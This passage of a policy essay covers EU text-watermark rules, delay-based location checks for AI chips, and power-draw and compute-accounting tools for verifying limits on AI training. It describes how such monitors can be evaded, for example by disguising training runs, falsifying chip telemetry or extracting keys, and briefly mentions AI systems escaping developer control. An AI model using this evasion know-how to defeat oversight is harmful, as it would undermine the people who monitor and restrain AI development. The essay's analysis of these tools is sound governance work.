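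This kind of feasibility clause gives people who build tools unusual influence. If a laboratory develops a better watermark and it becomes accepted practice, companies will have to match it without a new vote in Parliament. If nobody does, the legal standard stays where it is, however unsatisfactory, and companies can remain permanently exempt from requirements that existing tools can't meet. This gives the companies best placed to improve the technology some reason not to hurry.

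### Text over 200 tokens

The code's rule for text is the clearest case of officials requiring a method they knew was weak. Companies that sign must watermark any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, even though the code itself says the watermark may be less reliable than it is in very long text. In the worked example above, a detector missed about four in ten texts of 200 tokens, assuming one token per word.

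The threshold seems to reflect concerns about writing quality as much as detection. Critics complained that watermarks would make AI writing worse, and Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the drafters had discussed the threshold with major AI companies.

An earlier draft was more flexible, letting companies rely on fingerprinting or logging where neither watermarks nor metadata were reliable, as with text, according to the legal news service Mondaq. With logging, a company keeps a record of what its system wrote and checks suspicious texts against it. This can work on a short passage, but it requires the company to store its chatbot's replies to users. Bontcheva and colleagues kept logging in the final version only as an optional extra, with privacy safeguards.

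The code lets a company use a different method, even a single one, if it proves to the authorities that the method works at least as well. The company must prove this with recognized benchmarks, but none exist yet. Until they do, companies can rely on their own documented tests, which regulators may review. The code calls for "low error rates" without giving a number. The developer of a better method would therefore have to show that it matches watermarks whose error rates the big companies have not published.

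### Who can check the marks

AI companies must provide free detectors, but the code lets them restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology improves. In early December 2026, Anthropic was offering its text detector in a private preview to such groups and some businesses. Anyone could use its tool for checking file metadata.

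The restriction protects people from misleading results, but it also prevents ordinary readers from testing a suspicious letter they receive. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who gets a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The AI Act requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the detector, so a person who never suspects the content does not count as having been exposed to it.

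A detector can correctly identify Claude's text and still lead to a false accusation of cheating. Suppose a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. Anthropic says the translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every English word. A detector might report a z-score of 6, correctly indicating that Claude produced the English text, even though the student wrote the essay. A student accused of cheating may also be unable to see the evidence. The Commission's guidelines list translation among the minor changes that companies need not mark, so the watermark in this case goes further than the law requires.

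A watermark cannot show whether AI wrote a text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that a release drafted by a person could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to clean it up. If Claude corrects only a few commas, there will probably be too little to detect. People could therefore be falsely accused even when a match is correct, and this may be a greater risk than false matches. Schools and employers would do better to treat a match as a reason to ask how someone used AI than as proof of misconduct.

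### Imperfect labels and their critics

The argument for labels that are easy to defeat is that most people will not bother to defeat them. Someone who posts an AI image for fun, or a website that publishes thousands of AI-generated articles, will usually keep the default settings. If platforms detect the marks, they can label much of this material automatically, and fact-checkers can spend their time on the rest.

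A legal duty to watermark also removes a commercial reason to hold back, because a company has much less to lose if its competitors must do the same. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% had said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival's didn't. OpenAI gave other reasons for caution, including the effect on people who write in a second language.

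The most serious objection is that the people whose content most needs marking can avoid it. A propagandist can run a downloaded model on private computers and switch the marking off. Under the code, developers of such open-source models can address the removal of metadata with just a note in the documentation. California goes further by barring sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering one that does not add the required marks, starting in January 2027, according to a summary of AB 853 published by CalMatters. That will make unmarked systems harder to find, but it will not remove copies that people already have.

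Labels could help a skilled liar, because readers who get used to seeing them on AI images may assume that an unlabeled image is real. Anthropic's help page says that the absence of a mark does not show that a person made something, but few readers will check it before believing a photograph. Labels may also hurt honest users. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose view Uuk reports, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, which gives even honest users a reason to remove the marks.

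For images, audio and video, the case for labels looks stronger to me than the case against—

at least where platforms show the marks to viewers. The metadata rarely gives a false match, the watermark is a useful backup, and a wrong label on a holiday picture does little harm. For text, the marks are weakest on the short messages that people most often want to check, and a false accusation can cost someone a degree or a job. California's decision to leave text out seems wiser than the EU's decision to include it.

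### What the mandates changed

The basic methods predate the laws. Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022, the C2PA standard is older, and Google was using SynthID before any legal duty applied. The laws led more companies to use these methods. About 190 organizations had signed the EU code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. By early December, Anthropic had added text watermarks to its older models as well as its new ones, although on six of them the mark may be unreliable under some settings. It applies the marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to Europe.

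The mandates may also improve the tools. Detectors are required to work together by February 2027, which would spare readers from trying every company's website to check a suspicious image. One option in the code is a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. This would also avoid the extra false alarms that come from running dozens of tests. But so far, no public evidence shows that the law has made watermarks more accurate.

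The AI Act does not name a technique, and the code allows better ones, so the laws have not permanently fixed a weak method. But companies have built products around the current methods, and without a common benchmark nobody can show that a new one should replace them. An independent laboratory could provide much of the missing evidence by testing each company's detector on the same collection of human, AI-written, edited and translated texts, and publishing how many AI texts it missed and how many human texts it wrongly flagged.

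## Location checks for AI chips

A location check measures how quickly an AI chip answers a message from a server in a known place, which shows the farthest the chip could be from that server. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a detailed design, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in April 2024, about a year before members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject. By December 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built its own version, and the bill was part of a defense package that seemed likely to pass within days. This is about as good an example as supporters of building tools early could hope for, so it is worth checking how much the design contributed to the bill's progress.

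### Chips that disappear after the sale

The United States bars companies from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, Russia and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules, but it cannot reliably track where chips go after the first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In one case, more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

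Smugglers usually work through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes how a shell company or distributor imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. The *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

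Inspectors can visit a data center and count the chips, but visits are expensive and can be staged. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such replicas would fail a location check that requires a signed reply, because only a working chip could produce the signature.

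### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to track these chips. The satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. IAPS recommends measuring delay instead, in four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
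3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered. The number is different each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it.
4. The server converts the time taken into the greatest possible distance between itself and the chip.

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most this far from the server:

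5 × 200 = 1,000 km

A smuggler might use radio or laser links, which can carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Nothing travels faster, so whatever equipment the smuggler uses, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds (5 milliseconds each way) can be at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km away.

IAPS gives an example using real internet delays to a server in Osaka. A Japanese company buys two chips, installs one in Tokyo and illegally resells the other to a company in Shanghai. The last column applies the speed of light in a vacuum to the same delays.

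| Where the chip is | Round trip to Osaka | Maximum distance through fiber | Maximum distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

A circle of 933 km around Osaka does not reach China, so the Tokyo chip passes. The Shanghai chip fails, but the check does not show that it is in Shanghai, because its circle also contains Tokyo. Officials would know only that they had a chip to investigate.

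The check cannot pinpoint a chip's location because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. A fast reply can come only from a nearby chip, but a slow reply can come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection.

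Officials have to choose which speed to assume. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to 1,400 km and reaches parts of China, so an honest owner fails the check. Using real delays, IAPS found that honest chips might fail more than half the time under this assumption. More servers would help. With a server in Tokyo and a 2-millisecond round trip, the chip would have to be within 300 km even at the higher speed. IAPS suggests a few servers for each region far from restricted countries and one for each major city in places such as East Asia, or several dozen in all.

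Location checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they cannot track chips in transit, which is when smugglers usually divert them. If officials had a registry of every chip sold, they would at least notice that some never responded to a check. Finding out who is renting a chip over the internet, or what it is computing, requires other tools.

### Ways to cheat

A smuggler can easily slow down a chip's replies. This would be a serious problem for a system that estimated a chip's exact position, because added delay can shift the estimate by as much as 1,000 km. In one study cited by IAPS, attackers who did this had a 74% chance of escaping notice. But delay doesn't help the smuggler if the system only checks whether the chip is close enough to an approved server, because a slow reply fails the check.

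Making the replies faster is more useful to a smuggler, who could lease dark fiber, spare cable that one customer can use privately to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Signals in dark fiber cannot exceed the speed of light in glass, but they can travel faster than a more lenient limit assumes. Suppose officials want fewer failures among chips whose reported locations are true, so they assume that ordinary traffic covers only 100 km per millisecond and treat a 10-millisecond round trip as proof that a chip is within 500 km. A chip 900 km away on a private line could then pass.

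An attacker could also take over the landmark servers and make them report false times. This is a reason to keep the servers out of restricted countries, even though placing them there would give more precise results.

The most serious weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracted it from a chip in Shenzhen could put it in a cheap computer next to the server in Kuala Lumpur. That computer would sign challenges in the chip's name and answer quickly, so a fast reply would no longer show that the chip was nearby. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure chips, argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing hardware.

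Another approach is to recognize the chip itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between chips, and Reuel and colleagues suggest using them as a hard-to-copy identifier. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) applies this idea to location checks.

The main defense is that each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys. The chips in the Russian case were worth up to $37,500 each. If extracting a key costs a few hundred dollars, smugglers will do it, but if it costs $20,000 or often destroys the chip, most will not. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a check would still be useful if it only made smuggling more expensive.

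### Cost and field tests

In 2024 IAPS expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Transformer attributes the increase to using 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, while the original design had several dozen at no more than $6,500. Even the low end of the new server estimate is about ten times the earlier annual cost. The estimates for train control grew by a similar factor, but Nvidia could easily afford these servers.

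No one has yet reported a large field test on AI chips. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using ordinary Google cloud servers, so a special network may not be necessary. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary", and neither they nor Transformer give its accuracy or cost. For delay-based methods in general, IAPS cites recent results with a median error of less than 10 km where landmark servers are plentiful and well placed. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locating ordinary internet-connected computers to within 100 km across a large part of the area it covered. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but neither figure comes from AI chips in a smuggler's data center.

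Estimates of how soon the checks could be ready also differ. IAPS has suggested it could take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The timing depends largely on whether existing chips need only a software update. Critics of a short deadline say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but James Petrie of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

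Location checks nearly meet the working definition of a deployable tool. They are cheap and the basic method works, but nobody has shown how well it resists a determined cheater or settled who would run it. Chip makers, BIS or independent auditors could, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

### The Chip Security Act

Other groups were also working on this. The IAPS design cites a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that discussed location checks together with operating licenses for chips. It also cites a working paper from the research organization RAND that suggested limiting what chips can do by slowing the connections between them.

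Congress took up the idea because of smuggling. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that a member of the House planned a bill to verify where AI chips were after their sale. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act that month. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led a similar bill in the House, which gave the government 180 days to act. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the same year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

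In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. The recommendation was not binding. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still listed delay-based checks among the methods that nobody was using to enforce export controls.

Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, had objected to the bill in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Some companies may have sincerely wanted a standard they could follow, but a review would also have delayed the bill.

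The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a more flexible version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of a location check based on delay. Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move the evidence. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, ASF and GeoComply, which sells location technology, expect location checks to become the main method, and they may be right, although the bill would not require such checks.

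The committee's text calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment." This makes early work unusually valuable, because a method that becomes practical a year after the law passes may not count. The EU's rules on marking AI content instead require companies to keep up with the state of the art. If Congress keeps this wording, a chip maker that wants to avoid location checks has a reason to argue that they are not feasible yet, and anyone with a working prototype can answer that argument.

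### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia was building a location check while its trade association was questioning whether one could work. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company had privately demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software uses security features already in the chips and times their communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that the software is about as precise as services that locate people by their internet connection.

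Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, and in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the location technology as under development. Because the software is voluntary and smugglers have no reason to install it, the government would have to require it or something like it to enforce export controls.

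Even customers with nothing to hide may dislike a chip that reports its location to an American company or government. IAPS replies that its method lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without letting anyone monitor them at will. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip times the exchange itself and proves only that it is in an allowed area, without revealing even its approximate position.

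These replies are persuasive for the timing check, which reveals a country at most, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on the number of chips and their performance and health. A competitor or an intelligence agency could learn far more from that data than from the chips' country. Congress could largely avoid the problem by requiring only the timing check and leaving the rest optional.

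Foreign buyers may distrust American chips however they are designed. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, hidden features that would give outsiders access. Nvidia denies that its chips have any. The company's critics and supporters agree that it could lose sales if customers came to see its products as instruments of the US government, and some of those sales would go to its Chinese rival Huawei.

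One reply is that a chip can prove its location without becoming less secure, as software experts told Reuters. Another is that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity when Transformer looked at the question in 2025. IAPS adds that location checks could increase trade. If officials could confirm that chips sold to Malaysia stayed there, they would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar case in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

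China's suspicion is not a strong argument against the checks, because the controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China. The opinion of buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf matters more. These buyers cannot easily inspect Nvidia's software, so assurances from Nvidia or Washington may not satisfy them. Letting outside experts examine the code would probably reassure them more.

### From location checks to remote shutdown

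Critics also fear that the US government will one day be able to switch off chips that report their location. Some supporters of location checks have proposed something very close to this. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot confirm where it is. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* suggests combining location checks with licenses that chips need in order to run, and with limits on their usefulness in restricted regions.

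The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that would hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." The Commerce Department therefore could not use this law to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not stop a company from adding one or a later Congress from requiring it.

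A location check does not require any control over the chip, which only has to sign a number and send it back. Engineers would have to design and install a separate feature to switch the chip off remotely, and customers could object when someone proposed it.

If location checks can't shut chips down, a smuggler who already has 10,000 chips in Shenzhen can disconnect them from the landmark servers and keep using them. Officials can investigate the seller and block the next order, but they cannot get the chips back. If the checks reveal that many chips are missing, some members of Congress will probably ask why the chips still work. The fear that the checks will later be extended seems reasonable to me, and it is a good reason to write a narrow law, but not to give up location checks.

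### The Nvidia hearings and the defense bill

A feasible design was not enough to get the Chip Security Act through Congress. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another export control, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defense bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, a member of the association, had announced its own tracking software three months earlier.

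Foster later said that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had responded differently, saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. The checks could still fairly be called "untested", since nobody had published a test against people trying to cheat, but it had become hard to argue that they were impossible.

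Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, helped smuggle chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified in Congress in the first week of December 2026, and members of both parties asked whether Nvidia had knowingly allowed chips to reach China.

On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this was the last approval the bills needed. House Republicans released the package's text on December 8, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of December 9, Congress had not passed the package,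 and negotiators may have changed details of the committee's version.

The defense bill itself was a large advantage because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending.

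The scandal and the defense bill explain the timing of the Chip Security Act's advance much better than progress in location checks does. The best evidence is that the other two bills in the package advanced at the same time, though neither depends on a new way of locating chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that all three bills had been in the works for months and that criticism of Huang and Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to back them.

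The design probably had more influence on what the bill contained. It gave legislators worried about smuggling something specific to ask for, and the prototype and Nvidia's software made the industry's main technical objection less believable. Without them, Congress might still have required audits, but it would have had little reason to mention location checks.

If the bill becomes law with the committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to choose a method. It could use some of that time to run location checks on a few thousand chips in Malaysia and Singapore, and pay a team of engineers to try to defeat the checks. The results would show how many chips fail even though they are where their owners say they are, and how much it costs to extract a key. Those are the two figures the department most needs.

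## Tools for verifying a halt or limit on AI development

No government has decided to halt or limit AI development, but engineers are already building the tools inspectors would need if one did. To verify an agreement to stop training, inspectors would need to know what chips are doing, which a location check can't show.

### What a halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments could use to halt or restrict AI. All three authors work at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement to do this. They rated how ready the technology for each measure was in mid-2025. They rated 15 measures high, meaning that no technical hurdle remained, 12 medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort, and 8 low, meaning that there was no working prototype.

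| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centers or watching them continuously | Moving chips into a few registered data centers | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new factories; confirming that a factory has closed | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Confirming that new chips contain monitoring hardware |
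| Use of chips | Setting a limit on training; controls at the data center | Defining dangerous abilities; choosing which data centers to monitor; chips that run models but can't train them efficiently | Monitoring through the chip or through software; limits on home computers |
| Oversight of developers | Mandatory reports; outside tests of models; whistleblower channels; espionage | Safety inspections; auditors inside companies | AI systems that act as auditors |
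| Spread of models | Limits on publishing models; access for approved users only | Protecting model weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain chips, or that nobody can retrain |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to help with AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' computers | None |

The grades leave out law and politics. Tracking key researchers requires no new technology, but it would mean recording where private citizens are and whom they work for. The high grade that Barnett and colleagues give to data center controls also looks too generous, because it covers both switches that turn chips off and the identification of workloads from outside. Cutting the power to a building is easy, but identifying workloads was still at the prototype stage in late 2026. Location checks have advanced beyond their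 low grade, since engineers have now demonstrated them on real chips.

Which measures matter depends on how far AI has advanced. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training may be enough. Afterwards, governments would also have to control who runs or modifies the model. Barnett and colleagues also list emergency measures for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Shutting down a data center that hosts such a system is fairly straightforward, but they doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers.

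One of the simpler plans is to stop making advanced chips. Only a few dozen factories can make them, and the factories are so large and expensive that rival states could easily check whether they were running. But stopping production would not affect the chips that companies already own.

Governments could order companies to switch off their AI chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that this could be very costly, because the same chips may run valuable or critical services. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who claims no expertise, concludes that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers, and verification tools would mainly be useful for letting them reopen.

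### Recognizing training by its power use

To train a model, a chip processes a batch of data, works out how the model's weights should change, and updates them. A chip that answers customers' questions does only the first step. This difference affects how much power the chip draws from moment to moment, and in 2026 several teams tested whether an inspector could use power draw to recognize training.

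The easiest place to look for hidden training is the chip. Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to build the MIRI classifier, which never reads what is on the chip. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. The classifier correctly separated training from other work 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs. They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on each disguise without having shown it that one before. It caught at least 90% of the training for 15 of the disguises, but only 43% for the hardest.

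The chip's owner also controls the software that reports these readings, so the owner could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore works against a dishonest owner only if the hardware prevents tampering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the best-known design for such hardware is still at an early stage.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, customer use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The weight-update step was the easiest to recognize because the chip's power briefly dips.

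Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four kinds of disguise, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule specifically to detect the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. Inspectors using such a sensor would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to monitor it on site continuously.

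Both methods need examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the reverse approach. The company declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the power pattern of that work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip's power pattern differs from the recording. In a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

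The monitor is reliable only if the recording of permitted work is complete and uncorrupted. If inspectors forget to record some of that work, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly, so they at least know something is wrong. But if the company corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know is training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

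At the observed rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise one together, as should happen during a large training run. Kimpson tested one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gargiulo and Kulp also used one chip, hosted by the same company, Amodo Design.

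A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. Chips that train a model together compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

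Only an extreme version of one of the eight disguises hid training from this method, and metering over a full day still detected at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, the disguise increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93% to 267%. But the power data were simulated, and the team had to construct the pattern of customer use itself. Other equipment that cycles about once a second would also trigger the alarm.

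These results are encouraging for a field that *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes as a small group of engineers. None of the prototypes is deployable yet, because each has run only on small numbers of chips or in simulation. Since any one method may fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification. Some use the chips, others use equipment outside them, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs, so a company that evades detection by power meters might still be reported by one of its hundreds of engineers.

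### Counting operations

Power monitoring can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Compute accounting estimates how much work it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) approaches this through power records, by calculating the most hidden computation that a given record would allow. Inspectors can also get a rough answer from the number of chips:

operations = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

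Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. For a training run of 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips would need:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

| Chips | Run of 10^25 operations | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

If an agreement banned runs of 10^26 operations, inspectors could largely ignore a site with 1,000 chips. A company with 100,000 chips could break the rule in a month, so inspectors would have to know what those chips were doing. Disguising a run would make it take longer. If the figures of Kimpson and colleagues held for large runs, hiding a 290-day run would stretch it to between 560 and 1,060 days.

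*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests excluding small sites in this way, but warns that companies are getting better at training one model across many sites. Training that would take one site with 1,000 chips 7.9 years would take ten such sites about 290 days, if the connections between them did not slow the work.

A more ambitious version would account for all of a company's computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise break the limit on chips that nobody was monitoring.

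*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) works out a limit based on these reports. In its example, a company cuts the share of computing it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, mostly by serving more customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say a year is most likely not enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

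On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for a cap on a company's total research, but it would not be for a ban on single large runs. A company with a million chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, and 6% of that is enough for seven runs of 10^26 operations.

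Auditors would also need to know which work counts toward the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They would exclude some safety research and product development so that companies could continue it, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI. Every exclusion gives companies a reason to relabel their projects as exempt work.

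### Smaller training runs

Tools that detect large training runs are useful only if dangerous models need such runs. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this when he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set benchmark records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

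Under the Biden administration's executive order, developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. If that rule were still in force, it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Governments could lower the threshold to 10^25, the level in the EU's notification rule, but a site with 10,000 chips can complete such a run in a month, so inspectors would have to cover many more data centers, most of which would be doing ordinary work.

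Kaplan's disclosure is less of a problem for the power sensors, because they detect training regardless of the run's size. Kimpson's monitor detected episodes as short as five seconds. The harder problem is deciding where to put the sensors. A meter on a building's power supply may also have trouble detecting smaller runs, since the main training run in the simulation used 90% of the power that went to AI work. A smaller run in a large, busy data center would produce a fainter rhythm in the building's power use.

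*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, called this very bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One example was *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. As backslashN describes it, the plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters can exploit them too, publication would also help secret projects.

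Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covered most models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more computation. The important quantity is the computation needed for the dangerous abilities. If one of those models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. But another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, or 96 days on 10,000 chips.

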